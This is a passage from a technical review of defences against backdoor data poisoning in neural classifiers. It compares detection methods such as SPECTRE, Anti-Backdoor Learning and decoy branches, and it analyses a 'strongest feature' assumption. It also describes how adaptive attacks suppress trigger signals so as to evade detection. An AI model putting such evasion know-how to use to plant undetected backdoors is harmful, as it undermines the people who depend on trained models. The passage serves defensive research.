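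The guarantee for these estimators assumes that the clean data follow a multidimensional bell curve. SPECTRE therefore also depends on an assumption about the clean data, but it applies that assumption to their representations, where a bell curve is at least more plausible than for pixels. The number of examples the estimators need also grows with the square of the dimension. In these experiments, the representations had 4,096 dimensions and each class had only 5,000 images, so SPECTRE first projects the data onto a much smaller number of directions.

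It also changes the score. If the poison lies in several directions at once, the top direction captures only part of it. If the defender adds up all directions equally, noise in the irrelevant ones can hide the poison. Hayase and colleagues use a compromise between the two,

$$\tau_i = \frac{\tilde h_i^\top Q_\alpha \tilde h_i}{\mathrm{Tr}(Q_\alpha)}, \qquad Q_\alpha = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde\Sigma - I)}{\|\tilde\Sigma\|_2 - 1}\right),$$

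where $\tilde h_i$ is a whitened representation and $\tilde\Sigma$ is the covariance of all of them. With $\alpha = 0$ every direction counts equally, and as $\alpha$ grows the top direction dominates. They set $\alpha$ to 4. In one test with 250 poisoned images and two different single-pixel triggers, this score left 30 of the poisoned images in the data. Counting all directions equally left 69, and using only the top one left 97.

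SPECTRE improves on spectral signatures most when the attack is small. A single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10 reached an attack success rate of 63% with 125 poisoned images. Spectral signatures removed the backdoor completely when there were 512 or more poisoned images, but failed between about 64 and 256. In that range the method deleted clean images and kept poisoned ones, and the retrained network was more vulnerable than one trained with no defence. SPECTRE removed the backdoor at every attack size Hayase and colleagues tried.

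### Two attacks that avoid separation

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues had seen no obvious way for an attacker who controls only the data to get around their defence. Attackers can add a term to the loss that makes poisoned and clean representations alike, but only if they also control training. Qi and colleagues showed that poisoned data alone can be enough to get around the defence.

They compared eight attacks on CIFAR-10, each using 150 mislabelled or otherwise harmful images (0.3% of the training set). Six were existing attacks. The other two, Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch, were designed to weaken the trigger's signal in the representations. The table gives the share of these images that each defence removed, and the attack success rate of a network retrained after SPECTRE. All figures are averages over three runs.

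| Attack | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | Attack success after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (small patch) | 98.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.8% |
| Blend (pattern over the whole image) | 53.8% | 0.0% | 96.4% | 5.7% |
| ISSBA (trigger differs for each image) | 63.5% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 1.0% |
| Dynamic (trigger differs for each image) | 87.8% | 30.6% | 99.8% | 7.7% |
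| Label-consistent (clean-label) | 94.4% | 33.3% | 100.0% | 1.6% |
| TaCT (works on one source class only) | 62.9% | 33.1% | 100.0% | 1.7% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 13.3% | 0.0% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| Adaptive-Patch | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.8% |

SPECTRE removed at least 96% of the poisoned images in every standard attack but almost none in the two new attacks. In the six cases where it succeeded, it deleted only about 0.2% of the clean images. Spectral signatures deleted more than 4%, because the method removes 225 images from each of the ten classes to find 150 poisoned images in a single class.

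The clean-label row is evidence that poisoned examples can separate for reasons other than retaining the features of another class. However, that attack makes its images harder to recognise, so training favours a strong response to the trigger.

SPECTRE probably scored 0% on Adaptive-Patch because it deleted images from the wrong class. In this comparison, it deleted images from only one class, the one that looked most unusual. Deleting 225 images at random from the right class would have caught about 4% of the poison.

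The separation vanished because Qi and colleagues worked against two of its supposed causes. They arranged the training data so that the trigger did not always indicate the target class. A network that responded to the trigger with one overwhelming signal, or followed a simple shortcut rule, would get some training examples wrong. To fit the data, the network had to combine the trigger with the content of the image, so the representations of poisoned images kept more of that content. The researchers also made the trigger weaker and more varied in training than at test time, which made the poisoned images less similar to one another. The trigger still worked when the attacker used it at full strength.

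Using fewer poisoned images does not have the same effect. With only 50 poisoned images, the ordinary Blend attack succeeded 69.7% of the time, and SPECTRE still removed 84.0% of those images.

Qi and colleagues still found some difference between the poisoned and clean images when they used their knowledge of which were poisoned to fit the best straight boundary between the two groups. A defender would have to find a boundary without that knowledge.

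### What the attacker gives up

An attacker who suppresses the trigger's signal also makes the backdoor less effective. Qi and colleagues measured this for Adaptive-Blend. They kept the number of mislabelled images at 150 and made the trigger a less reliable sign of the target class in nine equal steps.

| Suppression | Attack success without a defence | Poison removed by SPECTRE | Attack success after SPECTRE |
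|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
| Step 1 | 86.5% | 45.3% | 29.2% |
| Step 2 | 83.9% | 37.1% | 37.9% |
| Step 3 | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| Step 4 | 74.1% | 0.0% | 78.2% |
| Step 9 | 56.5% | 0.0% | 62.8% |

From the first row to the last, attack success without a defence fell from 89.0% to 56.5%, and SPECTRE's removal rate fell from 67.3% to zero. (It starts below the 96.4% for the ordinary Blend attack because the trigger was already weaker and more varied in training.) The removal rate had already reached zero at step 4, when the attack still succeeded 74.1% of the time. Since further suppression only makes the attack worse, an attacker could stop there and lose about 15 percentage points of attack success rather than 32.5.

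An attacker who wants to avoid detection can also use only a limited number of images. As Qi and colleagues raised the number of mislabelled images towards 1,000, the defences began to detect them again. They explain that the network learns a strong signal for the pattern from so many examples, despite the suppression. Tran and colleagues' condition for guaranteed detection also becomes easier to meet as the number of poisoned images grows. With 150, about 3% of the target class is poisoned and the means must be about 14$\sigma$ apart. With 1,000, the share is about 17% and 6$\sigma$ is enough. This helps a defender only against attackers who need many images, and 150 were enough for these two attacks.

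SPECTRE's excellent results on standard attacks do not carry over to every dataset. On the German traffic signs, it removed all of the BadNets poison but none of the poison in three other standard attacks, Blend, Dynamic and TaCT. The classes in this dataset have very different sizes, and SPECTRE may again have searched the wrong one. The two adaptive attacks also do not defeat every method of this kind in every setting. On the traffic signs, spectral signatures, the older method, removed 43.0% of the Adaptive-Blend images and 74.4% of the Adaptive-Patch images, along with 18% to 25% of the clean data. It also removed more than half of the poison in both attacks when the victim trained a different network, VGG-16, on CIFAR-10.

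### Where newer measurements find traces

An attack whose poisoned examples don't form a separate group in the representations may still be visible elsewhere. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) measured ten attacks on four image datasets in the input, the representations and the parameters. In the input, they compared images with and without the trigger. In the parameters, they looked for parts of the network that react strongly to the trigger or have unusual influence on the output. Some of the attacks are not data poisoning, because they require control over training or over the finished network.

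The study confirms that Qi and colleagues' attacks leave little separation between poisoned and clean examples. At a poisoning rate of 0.3% on CIFAR-10, the silhouette score was 0.355 for BadNets and 0.276 for Blend, but 0.149 for Adaptive-Blend and 0.050 for Adaptive-Patch. Narcissus, a newer clean-label attack, scored −0.007 and still succeeded on 98.9% of triggered images. Clean-label poison therefore does not always stand out, although SPECTRE had caught all of it in the older clean-label attack. The drawback of Narcissus is that its trigger changes test images about twice as much as Blend's does.

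A second measure of the representations, which compares clean inputs with triggered test inputs, ranks the attacks differently. It gives Adaptive-Blend (2.10) almost the same score as ordinary Blend (2.08). The two measures probably disagree because the silhouette score uses the poisoned training images, in which the trigger is weaker. If so, a defender who filters the training data sees almost no sign of the poisoning, but one who monitors inputs to the trained network may still see the trigger clearly.

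Across all the attacks, a small trace in the input, the representations or the parameters was a weak predictor of small traces in the other two. The rank correlation between measures of the input and measures of the representations was −0.09, and between the input and the parameters it was −0.28. The correlation between representations and parameters was somewhat higher, at 0.42. No attack left the smallest traces in all three places. Grond, the best attack overall, was only slightly better than the median in the place where it did worst.

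Tajalli and colleagues also warn that a failed attack can look like a well-hidden one. Adaptive-Patch succeeded 92.2% of the time on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 0.3%, but less than 3% on each of the other three datasets. On one of these, Adaptive-Patch's silhouette score was below zero, as one would expect if the network never learned the backdoor. The adaptive attacks are less reliable than the CIFAR-10 results suggest, although Adaptive-Blend still succeeded more than 80% of the time on two of the other datasets.

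Whether an attack leaves a separate group depends on the network too. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, found that the poisoned examples of the Blend attack separated from the clean ones in a ResNet-18 but mixed with them in a GoogleNet, both trained on CIFAR-10. They argue that the backdoor must then show in the final layer. Write $f(x)$ for the representation of a clean image, $\delta$ for the shift that the trigger causes, and $w_t$ and $b_t$ for the weights and bias with which the final layer computes the score of the target class $t$. The attack succeeds if, for every other class $j$,

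$$(w_t - w_j)^\top f(x) + (w_t - w_j)^\top \delta + (b_t - b_j) > 0.$$

The first term is negative for an image that belongs to class $j$, so the other two must together outweigh it. A large shift $\delta$ can do this, and tends to produce a separate group. If the shift is small, training has to adjust the weights or the bias of the target class instead, both of which can be inspected. In the ResNet-18 with the Blend attack, for instance, the target class had the largest bias.

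*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) uses a small clean dataset to compute, for each class, the smallest single shift that would move every clean representation into that class. The shift is unusually small for the target class, because training on the poisoned examples has moved that class's boundary towards the clean data. This shift also closely resembles the one that the real trigger causes.

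This seems to contradict the usual explanation, in which the trigger's signal is unusually strong. But SPECTRE had already shown that a trigger can stand out without causing a large shift if clean examples vary little in the same direction. A small shift can also change the predicted class if the final layer is sensitive to it. How strong a trigger looks therefore depends on whether one measures the size of the shift, its size relative to the variation among clean examples, or its effect on the output.

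Yu and colleagues tested their scanner, which examines only the final layer, on more than 5,000 networks with backdoors, covering 12 architectures and 20 kinds of trigger. The scanner detected 97.17% of these networks and raised a false alarm on 0.95% of clean ones. Yu and colleagues chose which signs of tampering to look for by checking how well they worked on known attacks, so the results are weaker evidence about how it would do against an attacker who tries to avoid those signs. The scanner reports only that a network has a backdoor and which class it targets. A defender who wants to clean the training data would still have to find 150 poisoned images among the 5,000 or so in that class.

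## Are poisoned examples learned faster than clean ones?

Poisoned examples may also be detectable during training. If the network can predict the label more easily from a trigger than from the content of the image, it should learn the trigger first, and the loss on poisoned examples should fall before the loss on clean ones. A defender could therefore look for poisoned examples by recording each example's loss in the first few epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training set). This method relies on another form of the strongest-feature assumption, in which "strongest" means "quickest to learn". The assumption is reliable for large attacks with conspicuous triggers, but much less so for small attacks and for poisoned data designed to be hard to learn.

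### How fast the loss falls

Li and colleagues measured the loss for nine attacks on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 10%. In all nine, the average loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones. For six attacks, the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs. The other three were SIG, a clean-label attack that overlays a wave pattern, and FC and LBA, which work through the network's internal features.

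They also concluded that networks learn stronger attacks faster, measuring strength by attack success rate rather than by feature strength in Khaddaj and colleagues' sense. The three slow attacks have the lowest success rates in the paper's main results, but two of those rates are above 99%, so most of the support comes from the third attack, FC, at 88.5%. In a separate test with BadNets at poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, the loss on poisoned images fell faster at higher rates.

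Wu and colleagues looked for an explanation in the gradients, the directions in which training examples push the network's parameters. In the Blend attack, poisoned images had larger gradients than clean ones, and their gradients were more alike, especially early in training. That makes sense, because all poisoned images push towards one class while clean images push towards ten. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the gradients were still large and similar, but 50 images were too few to dominate training.

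Li and colleagues consider fast learning a weakness that attackers can hardly avoid. They argue that a hard-to-learn trigger would either work badly or need many more poisoned examples.

### Anti-Backdoor Learning

Li and colleagues give two reasons why deleting the examples with the lowest loss after, say, five epochs fails as a defence. First, the loss curves are averages, so some poisoned images still have a high loss and would stay in the data, and some attacks need only 50 or 100 images. Second, if the defender waits longer, many clean images reach a low loss too.

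Their own method, Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), widens the gap between the two groups and then removes the backdoor from the network. On CIFAR-10 it takes 100 epochs:

1. For 20 epochs, train as usual on every image whose loss is above a threshold $\gamma = 0.5$. If an image's loss is below the threshold, reverse the update so that it raises the loss.
2. Isolate the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which is 500 images.
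3. Train normally on the whole dataset for 60 epochs to restore the accuracy on clean images.
4. For the last 20 epochs, raise the loss on the 500 isolated images while lowering it on the others.

If $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ and $n$ is the number of examples, the first step minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \mathrm{sign}(\ell_i - \gamma)\,\ell_i.$$

At a loss of 0.5, the network gives the labelled class a probability of about 61%. An image with a loss of 0.8 gets an ordinary update, and an image with a loss of 0.3 gets a reversed update. This keeps the loss on most clean images near the threshold. Li and colleagues reason that the loss on poisoned images drops too quickly for the reversed updates to hold it there.

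The threshold makes a great difference. Against BadNets at a 10% poisoning rate, all 500 isolated images were poisoned. After 20 epochs without the threshold, only 26% of the 500 images with the lowest loss were poisoned, compared with the 10% that a random choice would give. Low loss by itself was therefore a weak sign of poisoning at that point, even in a large attack with a simple trigger. (On German traffic signs it was much better, at 89%.)

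Isolating 500 images leaves 4,500 poisoned ones in the data. If the defender deletes the 500 and trains a new network on the rest, the attack still succeeds 100% of the time. But in the last step of ABL the network unlearns a rule, and the same rule links the trigger to the target class in all 5,000 images. Let $B$ be the isolated set and $C$ the rest. The last step minimises

$$\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i\in C}\ell_i \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\ell_i.$$

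Each sum is an average, so an isolated image counts 99 times as much as one that was not isolated. The 4,500 remaining poisoned images still teach the network the rule, but they make up only 9% of the first average, while all of the second average works against the rule. After this step, the attack succeeded 3.0% of the time.

The balance gets worse as the poisoning rate rises. At 50%, about half of the first average supports the rule, but ABL still reduced the success rates of four attacks from 100% to between 5% and 27%. At 70%, two of the four attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time after ABL. Li and colleagues remark that a dataset with that much poison is useless anyway.

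Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10 at the usual poisoning rate of 10%, ABL lowered the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 7.7%. The best of the three other defences tested reached 20.4% and, unlike ABL, needed clean data. Average clean accuracy with ABL was 84.8%, slightly above the 83.6% of the undefended networks but below the 89.1% of a network trained on clean data. ABL did worst against an attack that builds its trigger from ordinary image features, which still had a success rate of 29.8%. ABL also worked against six attacks at a poisoning rate of 1%, where the isolated set is as large as the poisoned one, and reduced their success rates to 13.4% or less.

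### Easy clean examples

Some clean images are so typical of their class that a network learns them almost at once. ABL always isolates 1% of the data, so on CIFAR-10 without poison it makes the network unlearn 500 of these easy images. Li and colleagues found that this lowered accuracy only from 89.1% to 88.4%. But *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a drop from 91.2% to 70.4% with the same network design and dataset, and a drop from 99.3% to 83.9% on the traffic signs. The disagreement on CIFAR-10 probably comes from details of the training, but a defender who doesn't know whether the data contain any poison has to allow for the larger drop.

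Other defences use learning speed only to find a first batch of poisoned examples. He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *SEEP*, did this for text classifiers. Their score for an example is the average over all epochs of

$$\frac{1}{1-p},$$

where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the example's label. This exaggerates differences between very confident predictions, since a probability of 0.99 scores 100 and one of 0.999 scores 1,000. In a test on film reviews with rare words as triggers, the highest-scoring 5% of examples were mostly poisoned, and clean ones mixed in below that. In their main experiments 20% of the training set is poisoned, so a cut-off at 5% would miss at least three quarters of the poison. He and colleagues therefore take only the top 1% as a starting point and search for further examples with similar latent representations. The second half of the method thus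 relies on latent separability, the assumption that Qi and colleagues' adaptive attacks were designed to break.

*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) deals with easy clean examples by repeatedly selecting the examples with the lowest loss. It first keeps the half of the data with the lowest loss, which has a higher poisoning rate than the full dataset. A network trained on this half learns the backdoor more thoroughly, so more poisoned examples reach a low loss. Unlearning the other half at the same time strengthens the effect. The 10,000 examples with the lowest loss then have a very high poisoning rate, and the next round starts from them. The method works if the first round puts most of the poisoned examples in the low-loss half. If the network learns clean examples first, it would presumably concentrate those instead.

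### When the network learns the trigger slowly

Wu and colleagues repeated the measurements of learning speed on CIFAR-10 with three attacks. In most cases, the network learned poisoned images faster than clean ones, and both a higher poisoning rate and a more visible trigger sped up learning. With BadNets, however, the loss fell more slowly on poisoned images than on clean ones, even though the trained network had a high attack success rate.

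They suspect data augmentation, which randomly alters images during training. Wu and colleagues explained in an earlier version of the paper that such alterations can cut off a small patch. Without the patch, the image is an ordinary picture of a horse with the wrong label, so its loss stays high. Test images keep the patch, so the attack still works. This would also explain why Li and colleagues saw the BadNets loss drop to almost zero in two epochs, since they trained their backdoored networks without augmentation. The work on BaDLoss, a later detector, found other attacks besides BadNets that networks learn more slowly than clean data.

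The poisoning rate also matters. Wu and colleagues tested ABL against the label-consistent attack, which is a clean-label attack. With a poisoning rate of 10%, all 500 images that ABL isolated were poisoned, but with a rate of 5%, none were, although 500 images chosen at random would have included about 25 poisoned ones. If these rates refer to the whole training set, 10% is every image in the target class, so ABL succeeded only in an unrealistic case. Wu and colleagues also counted how often the network "forgets" an example, meaning that it classifies the example correctly in one epoch and wrongly in the next. Against the Blend attack, the network forgot poisoned images less often than clean ones only when the poisoning rate and the visibility of the trigger were both high enough.

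*Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Guo, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) has the most direct test at low rates, comparing poisoning rates of 5% and 0.3% (150 images) on CIFAR-10. The three attacks were a small patch, Qi and colleagues' Adaptive-Blend, and Freq, a clean-label attack with a high-frequency pattern. The table gives the share of poisoned images found by ABL, PIPD and ESTI, three defences based on learning speed. PIPD refines the set that ABL isolates using the network's activations, and ESTI adds a network trained on a small clean set.

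| Attack | Poisoning rate | Attack success without a defence | ABL | PIPD | ESTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 5% | 100% | 95% | 95% | 93% |
| Small patch | 0.3% | 99% | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 5% | 82% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 0.3% | 51% | 0% | 0% | 99% |
| Freq | 5% | 99% | 93% | 91% | 100% |
| Freq | 0.3% | 70% | 1% | 0% | 100% |

In these tests ABL isolated the 5% of images with the lowest loss, so a random choice would have found about 5% of the poison. At the lower poisoning rate, ABL found less than that against every attack. Guo and colleagues used a learning rate ten times lower than Li and colleagues and isolated the images after 10 epochs instead of 20, which may have hurt the method, but the same settings worked well enough for the patch at the 5% poisoning rate. The strongest evidence against Li and colleagues' argument is the patch at 0.3%,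 where the attack succeeded 99% of the time although the network did not learn it early.

ESTI's clean data helped a great deal on CIFAR-10, but it did not help reliably. On ImageNette, a set of larger photographs, ESTI found none of the patch images at 0.3%, and it found 7% of the Adaptive-Blend images at 5%.

Adaptive-Blend defeats ABL even at 5% because its cover images carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. Qi and colleagues added them to hide the poison in the latent representations, but Guo and colleagues point out that the conflicting labels also slow learning. The network then learns the clean images first.

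A defender can exploit this reversed order. One component of Guo and colleagues' defence compares each training image with a few verified images of every class, and keeps the image for training only if its label matches the most similar class. The check works as long as the network learns the content of the images before the trigger. At poisoning rates of 5% and 0.3%, it caught 98% and 95% of the Adaptive-Blend poison, but only 1% and 5% of the small-patch poison. At the lower rate, the network therefore learned the patch too slowly for ABL to detect but too early for the label check to work. A second component looks for images whose representations lie far from those of the verified images. Together, the two components found at least 86% of the poison in all six cases in the table, using ten clean images per class.

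### A decoy for the backdoor

Zhu and colleagues use learning speed to give the network an easy place to store the backdoor, which the defender can later remove, rather than to sort examples into clean and poisoned. Before training, the defender adds a shallow branch that runs from the input to the final layer, parallel to the main network. For a small network, this branch has only two convolutional blocks. During training, the prediction is a weighted average of the outputs of the branch and the main network.

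The decoy is too simple to learn much about objects such as birds or trucks, but it can learn a trigger quickly. In the first epochs, it had a higher attack success rate and a lower clean accuracy than the main network. Zhu and colleagues also compared the gradients that reach the two branches, which were equally large at the start. Within six epochs, the decoy's gradients on poisoned images were more than 20 times as large as the main network's for the BadNets attack and more than 1,000 times as large for SIG, while the gradients on clean images stayed equal.

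Without extra terms in the training loss, the main network would eventually learn the backdoor too. Some of these terms penalise the decoy and the main network for having similar representations or predictions. Others keep the decoy on the course it took in the previous epoch and the main network away from that course. After the defender removed the decoy, five attacks still succeeded 90.8% of the time on average without these terms, compared with 0.5% with all of them.

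Easy clean images cause trouble here as well, because the decoy picks up some of them early and the main network then has no reason to learn them. Zhu and colleagues solve this with weights that depend on entropy, a measure of how uncertain a prediction is. With $E_o$ for the entropy of the main network's prediction and $E_h$ for that of the decoy's, the main network gets the weight

$$w_o = \frac{E_o}{E_o + E_h},$$

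and the decoy gets the rest. If the decoy is already sure about an image, most of the weight goes to the main network, which then gets a chance to learn the image too. Fixed weights did not work as well against BadNets. Equal weights stopped the attack but reduced clean accuracy to 82.2%, and a weight of 0.9 for the main network gave 88.7% but let the attack succeed 92.3% of the time. The entropy weights gave about 90% accuracy and no successful attacks.

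The decoy lowered the average success rate of ten attacks from 94.5% to 0.4%, and clean accuracy fell by about one percentage point. The attacks were on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, mostly at a 10% poisoning rate. ABL did much worse in this comparison than in its own paper. With ABL, the attacks succeeded 28.2% of the time on average, and the Dynamic attack succeeded 94.2% of the time.

But the decoy has to be the right size. The success rate of WaNet, an attack that warps the image slightly, rose from 1.3% to 81.7% when the decoy had one block fewer, and to 80.4% when it had one more. Dynamic was similarly sensitive, while BadNets and Blend failed with every size. WaNet and Dynamic both include extra images that carry a trigger and keep their true labels, much like the cover images in Adaptive-Blend. A defender who doesn't know the attack can't directly check whether the decoy is the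 right size for it.

Zhu and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the defence. One attacker trained a copy of the network and adjusted each poisoned image, by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, to keep the copy as uncertain as possible about it. This should make the poison slower to learn. The attack succeeded 99.99% of the time without the defence and never with it. A second attacker used the copy to keep the decoy from learning the trigger, and succeeded 0.01% of the time.

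Zhu and colleagues' explanation is that the adjustments fit the attacker's copy and lose their effect in a network that starts from different random parameters. In the second attack, the victim's decoy still absorbed the poison first. These experiments are therefore good evidence that attackers cannot easily slow learning by tuning images to a copy, but weak evidence that the decoy would trap a backdoor that the victim's network does learn slowly. Cover images don't depend on a copy, since their labels conflict with the poison in any network. The ten attacks did not include Adaptive-Blend, and the lowest poisoning rate tested with the decoy was 1%, more than three times the rate at which ABL missed the small patch.

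## What does it mean for the backdoor to be the strongest feature?

Latent representations and learning speed are indirect signs of a trigger's influence, and attackers have found ways to suppress each while keeping control of the network. Khaddaj and colleagues define strength by how much poisoned examples in training change the network's output on other examples with the trigger, an effect the attacker needs more directly. They assume that no other feature with equally many examples has as large an effect.

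### Support, output and strength

A feature is a function $\phi$ that gives 1 for inputs with some property and 0 for all others. "Has cat ears" is a feature, and so is "has a red square". The support of a feature in a training set $S$ is the set of training examples that have it:

$$\Phi(S) = \{(x,y)\in S : \phi(x)=1\}.$$

The support of the red square does not depend on the labels. It contains every poisoned image and any clean image that happens to show such a square.

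Khaddaj and colleagues measure how well a network does on these examples by the margin, which is the network's score for the labelled class minus its highest score for any other class. The margin is positive when the network predicts the label. A poisoned horse has the attacker's label, so its margin is positive when the network does what the attacker wants. The notation $f(z;S')$ means the margin on example $z$ of a network trained on $S'$.

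The output function $g_\phi(k)$ is the average margin on examples with the feature when exactly $k$ training examples have it:

$$g_\phi(k) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\Phi(S)}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[f(z;S')\;\big|\;|\Phi(S')|=k,\ z\notin S'\big]\Big].$$

To compute it, one picks an example $z$ with the feature and trains many networks on random subsets $S'$ that exclude $z$ and contain exactly $k$ examples with the feature. One then averages the margin on $z$ over these networks and repeats the process for other choices of $z$. The subsets exclude $z$ because a network trained on it could memorise it. Excluding $z$ also limits $k$ to at most $p-1$, where $p$ is the size of the support.

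The strength of the feature is the amount that one more example adds:

$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1)-g_\phi(k).$$

Khaddaj and colleagues give the example of a rare dog breed. Adding one more photograph of the breed to the training data quickly improves the network's accuracy on it, whereas adding one more photograph with sky or grass makes little difference.

The strongest-feature assumption, their Assumption 1, compares the trigger $\phi_p$ with all other features $\phi$ whose support also has size $p$. For some $\delta>0$ and some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

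$$s_{\phi_p}(\alpha p) \ \ge\ \delta + s_\phi(\alpha p).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the fraction of the training set in each random subset, not the attack budget. If each subset is a random half of the training set, $\alpha$ is 1/2 and a subset contains about half of the poisoned examples. The number $\delta$ is how much stronger the trigger must be than every competing feature.

Equal support makes the comparison fair, because the effect of adding one more example with a feature depends on how many examples already have it. It also excludes many natural features. Blue sky, for example, appears in thousands of photographs, so it is not compared with a trigger that appears in 500.

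### An invented example

Suppose a CIFAR-10 training set has 100 poisoned images, each with a red square and the label "airplane", and 100 correctly labelled photographs of horses seen from behind. The table gives made-up average margins for both groups.

| Examples of the same kind in training ($k$) | Red square | Horses from behind |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8.0 | 2.0 |
| 25 | −5.0 | 2.6 |
| 50 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
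| 51 | 0.2 | 3.01 |
| 75 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| 99 | 6.0 | 3.3 |

With no red squares in training, the network recognises the frog or truck behind the square, and "airplane" scores 8 below the top class. At 50 poisoned images the two classes score equally, and with more than 50 the network predicts "airplane". The horses start at 2.0 because the network has already learned about horses from other photographs, and the views from behind add only a little.

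Random halves contain about 50 examples of each kind, so we compare the strengths at $k=50$. The red square has a strength of 0.2 there and the horses have 0.01, so the assumption holds for this pair with any $\delta$ up to 0.19. It holds even though the margin on the horses is still higher at that point, because strength is the slope of $g$ rather than its level.

But the assumption covers all features with equal support, and the definition allows any function from images to 0 or 1. Every set of 100 distinct images is therefore the support of some feature, including a set of 99 poisoned images and one clean horse. If training on the poisoned images doesn't affect the network's output on the horse, and vice versa, this feature is only about 2% weaker than the trigger, so $\delta$ can be at most about 0.004. Khaddaj and colleagues note that the definition should ideally allow only "valid"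 features, but they leave open which features are valid.

### What the red-square networks showed

Khaddaj and colleagues estimated $g$ for the red square from the 100,000 networks they had trained on random halves of the poisoned data. For each example they studied, they took the networks that had not trained on it, grouped them by the number of poisoned images in their training half, and averaged the margin within each group. The average margin keeps rising with the number of poisoned images when the example is poisoned, and stays flat when it is clean.

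The rise shows that the trigger has positive strength. The flat result for clean images shows that the poisoning doesn't change ordinary predictions, but not that natural features are weak. To measure the strength of "horse from behind", one would have to vary the number of such horses in the training data and see how well the network classifies others like them. This experiment varied only the number of red squares, so it motivates the assumption but doesn't test whether the trigger is stronger than the natural features.

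The published plot also covers only part of the curve, from 24 to 52 poisoned images. A random half of a dataset with 500 poisoned images would contain about 250, so the plot probably comes from a smaller attack with about 75. Even then, the chance that a random half contains none of the 75 is less than 1 in $10^{22}$. Random halves therefore show only the middle of the curve, and the value at zero has to come from networks trained separately without any poison.

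### Does an effective attack need a strong trigger?

The assumption has an advantage over those of earlier defences because it is connected to the attack's success. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that a network trained without poisoned examples should do badly on triggered inputs, since otherwise it would already be compromised, so $g(0)$ is low. If the attack works, $g$ is high when the training set contains all the poisoned examples, so $g$ must rise somewhere in between.

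They appeal to the mean value theorem, which states that a smooth curve must at some point be as steep as its average slope. Since $k$ is a whole number, simple addition is enough:

$$s(0)+s(1)+\dots+s(p-2) = g(p-1)-g(0).$$

At least one of these strengths must be at least as large as their average. For the invented red square, $g$ rises by 14 over 99 steps, so at least one step adds 0.14 or more.

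But the assumption concerns the step at $\alpha p$, and the large step can occur anywhere. Suppose a more powerful trigger raises the margin from −8 to 6 within the first 20 poisoned images, and $g$ then stays flat. This trigger is at least as good for the attacker at every $k$, but its strength at $k=50$ is zero, so the horses are now the stronger feature. Khaddaj and colleagues ran into this problem in one of their experiments, where the trigger's strength at $\alpha p$ was essentially zero.

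The guaranteed step also shrinks as the number of poisoned images grows. If the same rise of 14 is spread over 2,500 poisoned images, it averages less than 0.006 per image. The argument also doesn't limit how strong natural features can be. A network might at first mistake hairless cats for dogs and then learn to recognise them from a few dozen examples, with a curve as steep as the trigger's.

Clean-label attacks cause a further difficulty, because $g$ averages over the poisoned training examples with the labels they have in the dataset. In a clean-label attack, these examples might be images of birds with a trigger and the label "bird". A network trained without the trigger may still classify most of them correctly, so $g(0)$ can be high. The attacker wants the network to classify frogs with the trigger as birds, but the training set contains no such frogs. The attack success rate can therefore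 rise a lot without a large rise in $g$.

The assumption may hold despite this gap in the argument. Four of the eight attacks in Khaddaj and colleagues' main experiments are clean-label, and two of those four don't use the alterations that make the images harder to recognise. The researchers report that in these attacks too, the margin on poisoned images rose with the number of poisoned images.

### Would a stronger feature be a better trigger?

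Khaddaj and colleagues also defend the assumption by arguing that, if it were false, some other feature would be stronger than the attacker's trigger and would itself be a more effective trigger. There would then be no reason for a defence to identify the attacker's trigger rather than that feature.

The step from "stronger" to "more effective" needs more support than the paper gives it. When the network learns the trigger from 20 images, the horses have greater strength than the trigger at $k=50$, but no attacker would prefer them. The attacker cares about how far $g$ has risen in total, and strength measures only how fast $g$ is still rising at one value of $k$.

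A strong feature also need not be associated with any particular class. Suppose 500 photographs from all ten classes are badly blurred. Training on more of them may greatly improve the network's accuracy on other blurred photographs, which would make blur a strong feature. Blurring a photograph of a horse would still not make the network label it an aeroplane, because the blurred training photographs have all ten labels.

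Even a feature that belongs to one class may be hard to exploit. It is strong because some examples have it naturally, but an attacker has to add it to images of something else. An attacker can easily paste a yellow circle onto a photograph of a dog, but can't easily add the shape of a rare dog breed to a photograph of a truck without pasting in the whole dog, in which case "dog" is arguably a correct label.

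If the stronger feature really is a better trigger, though, the defender's aim changes from finding what the attacker planted to finding the most exploitable feature in the data. That suits a defender who wants to remove every such weakness, whatever its origin. It doesn't suit a defender who deletes images automatically, because they could lose a class such as tennis balls. The change is easier to accept if a person inspects the suspicious images before deleting them, or if the defender can replace them with more varied ones.

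Planted triggers may also deserve more concern than natural ones of the same strength, because the attacker already knows the trigger and presumably intends to use it. A natural feature is dangerous only if someone discovers it, so a detector that finds the natural feature and misses the planted one may leave the more likely attack in place.

### Spare capacity in the model

The assumption would be more plausible if there were general reasons for triggers to be easy to learn. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) studies when a backdoor is possible at all. Its setting has two classes, the true labels follow a fixed rule, and the learner picks a classifier from a given family that makes the fewest training errors. The attacker takes examples of one class, adds a trigger that leaves their true class unchanged, and gives them the other label.

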